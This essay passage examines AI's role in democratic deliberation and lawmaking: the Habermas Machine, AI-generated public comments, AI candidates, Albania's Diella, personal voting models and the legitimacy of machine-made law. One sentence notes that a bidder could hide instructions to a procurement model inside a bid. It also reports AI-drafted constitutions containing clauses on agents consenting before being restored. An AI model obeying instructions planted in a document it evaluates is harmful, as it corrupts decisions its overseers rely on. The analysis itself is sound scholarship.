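Grouping replies also hides how much something matters to people. A campaign asked disabled people what losing a benefit called PIP would do to their lives. One person might write about giving up a holiday and another about giving up a carer. Both replies could go under "loss of income", and an F1 score would count both classifications as correct. A tally of replies also doesn't measure public opinion, because people choose whether to reply. The Department for Transport therefore tells its analysts to write "a dominant view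 was" rather than "47% of respondents felt".

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries written by language models tend to under-represent minority positions.

### The Habermas Machine

Sorting shows where people disagree but does nothing to bring them closer. Google DeepMind built a system for that purpose and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that agreement will emerge when people reason together under fair conditions. It works with small groups, usually of five, who never speak to each other. A question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 takes about 15 minutes:

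1. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, using a method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
4. Members rank the best drafts themselves, and then each writes a criticism of the winner.
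5. The system writes and selects revised statements in the same way, and members vote again.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a modest margin. The mediators were fellow participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. But the system ran on Chinchilla, a now very old model, so a version built today would probably do better.

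The groups also became less divided, with agreement rising by about eight points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 points (60 − 40) and one split four to one scores 60. The average rise is roughly what would result if one person made that 40-point switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

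In another experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and agreement did not change. Mediation therefore made a difference, but it may not have to come from AI, because views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's.

The system took account of minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The round of criticism seems to have caused the increase, since people who disliked the first statement could object to it.

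### Assemblies and deliberative polls

Governments and researchers have long had ways to let ordinary people deliberate. In a citizens' assembly, such as the one Ireland set up in 2016, members chosen at random to resemble the population write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, and answer the survey again. The poll shows what people think once they know more, but participants don't write proposals together. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* makes the same criticism of many AI platforms, saying they offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools".

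Tessler and colleagues tried their system in a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. They discussed nine questions, meeting for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the event left out the experts and fact-finding of a real assembly, and the system does not check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief can end up agreeing on it.

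Language models could also translate, summarise and moderate for assemblies, but *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* describes this potential as largely unrealised. Recent work on the Habermas Machine also offers more proposals and criticism than use in the field. Nobody seems to have published a large independent replication of the original experiment.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the developers' follow-up, deals mainly with scale. It starts from a trilemma described by James Fishkin, the political scientist behind deliberative polls: it is hard to include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully, all at once. Elections sacrifice careful thought for mass participation, and assemblies do the reverse. AI might ease the conflict, but a statement that has to please thousands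 of people could be bland, and it would be hard to check whether the model had hallucinated some of the opinions behind it.

They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could inspect the result at every layer. The weakness is that the views of small minorities may be lost. If 5% of residents hold a view and are seated at random, about 60% of the tables will have no one who holds it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). Most of the other tables will have one supporter, and the view would then have to survive three rounds of compromise.

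Other critics object to the goal of these tools, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three of their papers from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the target of deliberation, so a machine that maximises agreement is based on a misreading of him. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of target, training data and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think that such tools take the politics out of decisions and bypass the organisations that normally mediate between citizens and the state.

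The rule for combining people's preferences can change which statement a group adopts. Suppose five people rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of ten, and all rate another statement 6. The first has the higher total, 37 to 30, and would also win a ranked vote by four to one. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would pick the second, because nobody rates it below 6. DeepMind's researchers had tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system before choosing a ranked vote. Each rule is defensible, but an assembly's members should know which one they are using, and perhaps choose it themselves.

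Volpe's objection is weaker than it seems, because a group statement can record a disagreement, and members may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. The platform Pol.is goes further, grouping people by how they vote on each other's comments and showing where the groups disagree. A clear account of a disagreement may be more useful to a legislature than a statement everyone can accept.

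Using AI may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. If people who distrust AI stay away, the assembly no longer represents them, even if the software treats every participant fairly.

### Comments that nobody wrote

Asking a model what people would say, instead of consulting them, would be cheaper still. US rulemaking allows a direct test because comments on proposed rules are public. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments from ten years and asked language models how proposed rules should change. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points that people had made.

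A low match doesn't by itself show that the models' feedback was poor, since a good point may be one that nobody raised. But their feedback was also more general than people's, with fewer citations and little personal experience. Most models agreed most with government bodies, sharing up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, sharing as little as 26%. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of commenter did not remove the skew. An agency that consulted such a model would get too much feedback that repeats the agency's own views.

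It would also lose material it uses. By the researchers' count, which relied on AI to match the texts, about 30% of commenters brought specialised knowledge. Agencies directly adopted the wording of 11% of the comments on clauses they changed and 26% of those on clauses they added.

AI can also write comments that arrive under real people's names. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board, which usually gets a handful of comments on an item, had received over 20,000 messages opposing the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three knew nothing about their message.

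The evidence does not fully support the headline. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and five replies are too few to show how many messages were fake. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of fakes could be from about 15% to 95%. The board had other reasons to vote no, including the cost to households, opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. Environmental and health groups have asked officials to investigate, according to Canary Media. The case does show that an agency with 20,000 messages and a vote approaching could not find out who had sent them.

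People can inflate a comment count without AI. Until September 2026, commenters on the US government's comment website could say that an attached file represented any number of people up to 999,999. Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* how they used this loophole to raise one count from 310 to over a million. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grants, but the true figure was about 164,000.

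The genuine total has also grown. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that published comments on the site averaged 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Much of that growth came before chatbots, and a few controversial proposals account for most of it. AI can also reword the letters in a campaign so that they are harder to recognise as copies, as it can with amendments.

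Agencies may respond by reading less. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, and none is known to have stopped reading them. But if a campaign uses a model to write 20,000 letters and an agency uses another to reduce them to one line in a table, an engineer who spent an evening on a careful reply may reasonably wonder whether to bother next time. Campaigns already make replies harder to sort. In the first check of campaign replies to the UK benefits consultation, F1 scores between Consult and the reviewers were only 0.42 and 0.46, and the score between the reviewers themselves was only 0.48, though scores were much higher in a later check.

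The best defence is to stop rewarding volume. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments as federal officials, note that US law requires agencies to weigh the substance of comments and sets no rule about their number. An agency that follows this law can treat 20,000 versions of one argument as one argument. Politicians on a board will find that harder, because they care how many voters are angry. They could find out from a random-sample poll, which a campaign can't flood with responses.

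### What deliberation is for

Some people want deliberation to stay human because they think its value comes from hearing reasons and changing one's mind. Others might say that a legislature needs a good text with broad support, and that it hardly matters how people arrived at it.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, reading other people's reasons did not change participants' opinions on average, so exposure to arguments was not enough. Yet some participants changed their minds without any conversation. The group statement may have set out the reasons in a way that made them easier to accept, or participants may have conformed to what looked like the group's view without being persuaded. Support grew for the majority side somewhat more often than for the minority side, which fits either explanation. Researchers could distinguish between the two by asking participants to give the best argument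 for the other side, and by asking for their opinions again a month later.

Taking part in deliberation matters for more than the text it produces. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives one reason for caution in its title, though better models may correct that fault. Even a perfect simulation would only predict the statement a group would have reached. The real members would still hold their old opinions and might see no reason to accept the statement.

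Almost no one affected by a law takes part in deliberating on it. When 100 people in an assembly change their minds, millions of others get only the text and some assurance that people like them wrote it. Changing minds matters most when the people who deliberate also decide, as in a legislature, where a member who is persuaded may vote differently. An AI model could usefully draft a compromise amendment for members to criticise, but if it instead predicted the compromise from their voting records, it would skip the deliberation that might have changed their votes.

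*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly proposes that AI prompt people to reflect, group their views and keep discussion civil, without reaching conclusions for them. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The Habermas Machine's developers acknowledge that a process in which nobody meets may not build trust, and that a policy people support in principle can fail in practice without that trust.

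Their own example of successful deliberation is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules counted time on the waiting list and expected extra years of life, and people objected that this might be unfair to the elderly and to urgent cases. Patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years and many rounds of argument to reach a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. AI could surely have sped up the drafting and summarising, but it is harder to say how much sooner it could have helped people accept a formula that would make some patients wait longer.

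## Proposals to let AI vote or hold office

Some people want AI to make political decisions as well as prepare them. A robo-legislator is an AI system that would decide what the law is, by voting on it or enacting it. There are three main designs. An AI could hold a seat and vote like any other member. A human could win the seat and promise to vote as an AI says, which needs no change in the law. Or each citizen could have a personal model that predicts their vote on every bill, and the legislature would add up the predictions.

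### AI candidates and the humans on the ballot

In 2017 the New Zealand entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen launched SAM, a chatbot that discussed politics with voters on Facebook Messenger. He hoped it could run in the 2020 general election. New Zealand accepts only citizens on the electoral roll as candidates, so SAM never appeared on a ballot.

Later campaigns put a human on the ballot. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo. His posters showed a robot, and he promised to let AI analyse petitions and the city's budget. He came third, with about 4,000 votes to the winner's 34,000.

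In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make all his decisions in office. He built the chatbot with OpenAI's technology and called it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a real person could run, but Miller himself was the candidate, so he stayed in the race. He won 327 of 11,036 votes in the August primary. During the campaign, OpenAI said it had acted against the bot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. If Miller had won, a private company could presumably have switched off the chatbot during his term or changed its decisions by updating the model.

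That July, the businessman Steve Endacott had stood for the UK parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could talk to an AI version of him at any hour and suggest policies. Local volunteers would then score the suggestions, and Endacott promised to vote for the ones they backed. He got 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total.

The Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party that had won no seats in the summer 2025 elections to the Tokyo assembly and the upper house, announced that September that an AI would become its leader. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, became the nominal leader. The AI was to decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources, while members would keep their own political positions. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, had much more electoral success with a more limited use of AI. He used an AI avatar to answer voters' questions when he ran for governor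 of Tokyo in 2024, and in July 2025 he won a seat in the upper house, where he casts his own votes.

We can learn little from these results about how well an AI would vote. They are also weak evidence about public opinion, since unknown candidates without a large party usually lose. In every case a human would have held the legal power, and the promise to follow an AI would not have been legally binding. Germany's constitution, for example, frees members of parliament from all orders and instructions, and a British member can break any pledge. Voters could check whether a member kept the promise only if the member published the exact question and the AI's answer before each vote.

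### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI public office, though in the executive rather than the legislature. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot for public services. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026). That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it to parliament as the world's first AI minister, responsible for removing corruption from public tenders. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026).

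The president's decrees were more limited than the announcement and gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those provisions, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure without any basis in the constitution or the law.

The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's notice, in which it says that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The court considered three grounds for reviewing the decrees and accepted none. It found that the wording could affect the prime minister individually but set no general rule and created no new powers or structures. It also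 found that the 39 members could not bring a case about a conflict between branches of government because they were not a party to one. Finally, it found no actual constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could examine, whatever the decrees called Diella.

The government kept Diella, its "AI minister", because Diella is not legally a minister. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees stay in force. The notice does not cover a harder case, in which an official awards a contract because Diella scored one bid above another. Under the court's general principle, the official would still hold the power and the responsibility.

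Diella's practical role has also stayed small. By August 2026, according to IntelliNews, the government had promised that people could audit Diella's decisions but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* describes the avatar acting as a spokesperson, presenting a reform to centralise procurement in a video message. Rama still has larger plans. At a forum in Paris, he said he aimed to run procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje*. Telegraf's *Rama* reports that he also plans a ministry for public administration and good governance, and described a transformed Diella as a "servant" that would take on part of the administration's work.

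Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The investigation continues, nobody has been indicted, and the contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders. An actor, Anila Bisha, has also sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.

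### A personal model for every citizen

César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist, proposed "augmented democracy" in a 2018 talk. He argued that direct democracy fails because nobody has time to study every bill, and that if a few hundred people are elected to do it, each must represent a great many others. He suggested that software could instead give everyone their own representative.

A citizen would choose an algorithm from an open marketplace and decide what data to give it, such as answers to questions or a record of what they read. The software would predict how the citizen would vote on each bill. Cautious users could approve every vote before it counted, and others could let the software vote automatically. The legislature would pass a bill if most of the votes supported it.

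This can work only if a model can predict what a particular person wants. Hidalgo tested that with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024). They used data from an online platform where people had chosen between pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, the main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on some of the choices and had them predict the rest. The models were right 69% to 76% of the time, while guessing would have been right about half the time.

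The predictions were also more accurate than a simple rule that assumed everyone would choose the proposals of the candidate closest to their own politics. This supports Hidalgo's case, because it suggests that a model can predict when a left-wing voter will prefer one of the right's ideas, which a party-line vote can't reflect. However, the models predicted the choices of liberal and university-educated participants significantly better than those of other participants.

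A larger study gave the model much more information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. It predicted about 69% of the answers correctly. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers about 81% of the time. The study therefore describes its models as 85% as accurate as the people themselves (0.69 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.85).

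The 85% figure is a fair measure of the technology but a poor guide to how often a personal model would vote correctly. A citizen who gives a different answer two weeks later may have been careless the first time or changed their mind, and a model working from an old interview would miss that change. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even a perfect model would be limited by the information in the interview, because two people can give the same answers and disagree about the next bill.

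### How prediction errors change a result

Wrong predictions might seem harmless if they cancel out across millions of people. Whether they do depends on how evenly they fall on the two sides. If *s* is the true share of supporters, *a* the share of supporters whom the model counts as opponents, and *b* the share of opponents whom it counts as supporters, then:

reported support = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

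Suppose 55% of citizens support a bill and the model misreads the views of a quarter of the people on each side. Measured support is then 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%, so the bill still passes, but by a smaller margin. In a large electorate, errors shrink a majority but do not reverse it, as long as the model misreads both sides equally often and less than half the time. In a town of 1,000 voters, chance could still reverse the result. If the errors were independent, this bill would fail about 3% or 4% of the time.

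Now suppose the model misreads 30% of supporters and 20% of opponents. It predicts 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 47.5% support, and the bill fails. The model still reads 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 74.5% of citizens correctly. A supplier could update the model, truthfully report that accuracy had fallen by half a point, and reverse the result of a close vote.

Errors of this kind are likely. If a bill helps people who left school early, and the model predicts graduates' views more accurately than other people's, it will tend to get more supporters wrong than opponents. The Brazilian study found that sort of imbalance. Using the same model for everyone makes this worse, because a single error in interpreting a bill could affect millions of predictions.

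The total can be corrected if the error rates are known. In the second example, (0.475 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.20) = 0.55, the true level of support. But the rates can differ from bill to bill, so officials would have to ask a random sample of citizens about each one. A random sample of 2,000 people already measures public support to within about two percentage points, without any personal models. Predictions could still help when the sample is small. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo found that adding predictions to a random sample improved the estimate of what all the participants wanted, as long as the sample covered less than about 30% to 40% of the participants.

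Correcting the total would not fix errors in individual votes. If a legislature holds 400 votes a year and a personal model predicts its owner's choice correctly 75% of the time, it votes against its owner's wishes about 100 times a year. A citizen who checked every vote would catch those errors, but would spend the time the system was supposed to save.

### Laws made by groups of AI agents

An AI with a seat would have to deal with other members, some of whom might also be AI systems. In two experiments, language models made rules together, and in both they behaved in ways that would matter in a legislature.

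*NomicLaw* used four invented disputes about AI, including one over a self-driving car collision. Each game had five rounds, and models could vote for their own proposals. A winning rule earned its proposer ten points, and a tie earned five. Some groups had five identical models, and others had ten different ones.

In the mixed groups, models voted for themselves between 3% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. In groups made up only of copies of the same model, Llama 2 voted for itself 87% of the time and Qwen 3 74%. Mixing models probably does reduce self-support, as the study concludes, but the groups also differed in size. A model voting at random would choose itself 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten, so size could account for some of the difference.

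Newer models did not seem more likely to win. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 mixed rounds and Llama 2, from 2023, won 16, while the newer Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Thirty rounds had no winner. Models in mixed groups changed their vote from one round to the next 72% of the time, which could mean that they responded to arguments or that they had no stable view. No outside experts judged the proposed rules, so we can't tell whether the best rules won.

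In Ricaud and Galushko's experiment with constitutions for AI agents, half of the 40 sessions included an authoritarian character, the "Hegemon", meant to oppose the others. The Hegemon voted against 94% of provisions when Z-AI's model played it, but for all of them when Mistral's model or Elephant Alpha did. The finished constitutions covered much the same themes with or without the Hegemon, partly because one vote could never defeat a provision.

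The order in which the software happened to load the characters had more influence than the Hegemon. It loaded them alphabetically by file name, so the Global Digital Rights Expert's proposals always came first. That character supplied 36% of the clauses the researchers could trace to a source, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. Human legislatures also give an advantage to whoever sets the agenda, but their members generally know who that is. The model that acted as secretary also reported some votes incorrectly, so an ordinary program should count the votes instead.

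The drafts were often less complete than they sounded. Eighty-six clauses dealt with shutting an agent down, but only 18 specified who could decide to do it. Another common idea was that an agent must consent before anyone restores it to an earlier version, but no clause addressed whether that consent would bind the restored version.

Ricaud and Galushko used fairly small, cheap models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *NomicLaw* used open models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models might play an opponent more consistently and leave fewer gaps. Neither paper proposes handing lawmaking to AI models. *NomicLaw* would limit them to assisting human deliberation, for example by offering different perspectives or flagging possible bias, with human oversight at every stage.

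Ricaud and Galushko call their assemblies "assistive, not autonomous". They leave legal judgement and the choice of what to discuss to people. Only 13 of the 40 constitutions included provisions about humans, so Ricaud and Galushko conclude that anyone who wants AI-written rules to include accountability to humans has to ask for it in the instructions.

### The case for AI legislators

The best argument for an AI legislator is that it could read the whole bill, every amendment and the laws they change before each vote. Human members often vote on texts they have not read, and usually follow their party. An AI could also explain its vote to any constituent who asked, at any hour. Giving each citizen a personal model would go further by letting their view count on each subject, so someone who wanted lower taxes and stricter pollution rules would not have to choose a party that offered only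 one of them.

An AI also has no campaign to fund or career to protect, and it does not need sleep. Nasha Niva's *In Albania, developers of the first virtual AI minister* reports the argument for Diella that an AI has no personal interests or relatives. This is a serious advantage in a country where officials take bribes. Rama told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

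Personal models could also represent people who never vote. About 40% of registered voters did not vote in the UK's 2024 general election, and non-voters are more likely than voters to be young or poor. Politicians have little reason to court them. If every citizen had a model that voted on every bill, a party that ignored these people would lose votes in the legislature.

The argument about attention is the strongest, but most of it supports an AI adviser as much as an AI with a vote. Members could have an AI read a bill, explain it and warn of conflicts with earlier promises, and then decide how to vote themselves. Supporters of an AI vote can fairly reply that members already have advisers and still vote with their party. Only a personal model would separate the vote from the party, and at 70% to 75% accuracy it would make many mistakes.

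The claim about bribery is weaker. A criminal who cannot bribe Diella could bribe someone who maintains it, chooses its data or writes its instructions. The charges against AKSHI's officials are unproven, but they show why the system's operators need as much scrutiny as its answers. A bribed engineer could also affect every tender, which a single bribed official usually cannot do. A bidder might also hide instructions to the model in the bid itself, a known way to manipulate language models.

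Models can be inconsistent even though they do not get tired. *LLM Voting* (2024), by Joshua Yang and colleagues, compared votes by GPT-4 and Llama 2 with those in a human experiment and found that the order of the options affected the models' choices. Those models are old, but a government could test a current one by reordering the same bids and checking whether the winner changed.

The promise to represent non-voters is the most attractive and perhaps the hardest to keep. Non-voters probably leave less evidence of their political views, so a model would have to infer more from their age, income or neighbourhood. If it was wrong, they would be the least likely to log in and correct it. Some also abstain deliberately, and a system that voted for them would override that choice.

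A legislature could try personal models without giving them any power. Each volunteer's model would predict how that person would vote on real bills, and the legislature would publish the totals before its own vote. Researchers would then ask a random sample of the volunteers what they wanted and report the models' errors separately for supporters and opponents, and for groups such as non-voters and people without a degree. They would also need to recruit volunteers from those groups, because people who sign up are likely to be unusually interested in politics.

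## Whether a law made by a machine could be legitimate

An AI system might one day write laws that leave people safer and better off than the laws any parliament passes. Whether people would have a duty to obey those laws is a separate question. Philosophers have long debated the same question about human lawmakers, because some people have always known more than others about what the law should be.

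### Better laws and the right to make them

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), judges legitimacy by both results and procedure, so good results alone are not enough. If only results mattered, a way of making laws would be a tool, and we should use whichever tool works best. Danaher doubts that anyone holds this view in its pure form, since it would justify treating witnesses cruelly if cruelty led to more accurate decisions. People who care only about procedure would have to defend a respectful process that produced terrible laws.

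David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) makes the best-known argument against rule by the well informed. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people any right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, which Estlund thinks expertise cannot provide.

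Estlund illustrates this with religion. If one religion is true and its clergy know what the law should be, a right to rule based on knowledge would let them govern everyone who doubts them. An atheist can object to that without proving the clergy wrong. Estlund concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. He excludes some views, such as the belief that one race may rule the others. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (Estlund, 2003), he had earlier named rule by those who know best "epistocracy", from the Greek word for knowledge.

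The argument applies almost unchanged to a machine, but its force depends on what people could reasonably doubt. If a system had correctly forecast the effects of new laws for twenty years, anyone could check the record, and dismissing the next forecast would be unreasonable. But making laws also involves choosing between aims. A city that must repair broken heating within seven days will have less to spend on its schools, and a perfect forecasting record would not show which matters more.

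Estlund debated the economist Bryan Caplan online in Cato Unbound in 2006. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Estlund argued that the expertise of economists or graduates does not justify their having power, because reasonable citizens could doubt that they make better decisions. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us", and that a majority bosses people around as much as a panel of economists would. In *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed that majorities give orders too and that some bosses are legitimate. He maintained only that knowing best does not make someone a legitimate boss.

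Thomas Mulligan, another critic, argues that Estlund's objections would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. A defender of democracy could reply that when votes are equal, the losers have to accept only that their opponents count as much as they do, whereas the subjects of an expert or a machine have to accept that its judgment is better than their own. I don't think this fully answers Mulligan, because someone who considers most voters ignorant may object to counting equally with them.

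Estlund argues that democracy's authority rests on both its fairness and its tendency to make good decisions. Tossing a coin between two bills would be perfectly fair because no one would have any influence over the result, but hardly anyone would feel bound by it. He compares lawmaking to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because the jailer thinks the verdict is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. Similarly, a citizen should pay a somewhat unjust tax if the legislature heard the objections and answered them. On this account, democracy has to do better than chance and better than any other method that all reasonable people could accept, but it doesn't have to do better than a machine.

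Supporters of machine-made law can point out that legislatures already defer to experts. Central banks set interest rates and medicines agencies decide which drugs may go on sale. In 2021 the Finnish parliament even held an experimental hearing with the language model GPT-3 in the role of an expert, as Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) mention in *Democracy by algorithm?*

These examples show that delegation can be legitimate, but the authority comes from the legislature, which gave the central bank its task and can change it or take it back. A legislature could delegate to an AI system on the same terms, perhaps letting it update the technical standard for boilers. Estlund's objection is to the claim that a system may set the standard simply because it would choose the right one, so it does not rule out this kind of delegation. The delegation's legitimacy would become doubtful if legislators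 could no longer judge when to take the power back. Danaher is less comfortable with existing deference, and thinks we should probably give it up if we could.

### The jury theorem and a shared adviser

There is also a mathematical argument for democracy, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is more likely than not to choose it, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) describe such results as the technical core of the case that democracies decide well.

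Three voters are enough to show how it works. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

That is slightly better than any of them alone. With 101 such voters, about 61 will be right on average, and the number seldom falls as low as 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If all 101 voters follow the same adviser, which is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes a better judge, but they are all wrong at the same time. The majority is then right 80% of the time, so it makes ten times as many mistakes as before.

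The majority becomes less accurate well before everyone follows the adviser. If 21 of the 101 follow the adviser and the other 80 decide for themselves, the majority is nearly always right when the adviser is right. When the adviser is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 80 are, which happens about 28% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.28 ≈ 86% of the time.

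In a large and closely divided electorate, an even smaller share of followers can matter. In a referendum with 100,000 voters who each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right if their mistakes are independent. The result changes if 5,000 of them follow a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. That is 5% of voters, about the share of UK voters who had used a chatbot to decide how to vote in the 2026 local elections. When the chatbot is wrong, the correct side can expect only 0.51 × 95,000 = 48,450 votes, so it loses. The majority's chance of being right therefore falls to about 80%.

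Real voters were never independent, because they read the same newspapers and listen to the same politicians. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. In a later review, also titled *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence. One reason is that people often become better informed by learning the same facts from the same sources.

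Voters who rely on the same source do not have to make the same mistakes, however. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that a common influence does not easily settle whether votes are independent. If a chatbot explains an issue and voters then weigh the explanation for themselves, each might be right 65% of the time while their mistakes stay independent. A majority vote among 101 such voters would then be right about 99.9% of the time. The theorem therefore counts much more against following a chatbot's recommendation than against learning from it.

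It also applies only where there is a correct answer, so it is not an objection to matching voters who have different values with different parties. The worry in elections is errors that push many voters in the same direction, such as Gemini recommending the AfD too often.

Legislators fit Condorcet's assumptions less well than voters do, since most vote with their party. A chamber of 101 members split between two disciplined parties contains closer to two independent judgements than 101. Its main protection against mistakes is the opposition, which has a motive to look for flaws in the government's bills. If both parties rely on the same model to analyse a bill, a flaw that the model misses may never come up in debate.

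Using several advisers would help if their mistakes were independent. If members were divided about equally among three systems, each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. With five systems, it would be right about 94% of the time. But Kolt expects AI agents in law to run on a handful of underlying models, so systems that look different would often make the same mistakes.

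### Reasons that people can follow and contest

Danaher's own objection concerns procedure. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer programs organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within that system. This can happen without machines seizing power or anyone losing a vote or a job. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

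Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve books together and kitchen goods together, so anyone could find things. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is space and records the location. This wastes less room and fills orders faster, but workers can't find anything without directions from the program. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher fears that public decisions could become just as hard to follow through gradual steps that each look like an improvement.

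In his view, a system is not legitimate just because people know its purpose. If software picks people for tax audits, those people need to be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every line of code. He says this is hard to arrange because companies and governments keep their methods secret, programs that learn from data often cannot show why they produced a result, and each program depends on many others.

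Danaher wrote before chatbots and had in mind programs that might give a taxpayer a risk score without reasons. A language model can give a reason for every clause of a bill in plain words and answer follow-up questions, which meets part of his objection. But the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. Rabanos and Spaić cite 2023 research that found models' explanations do not always show what led to their answers.

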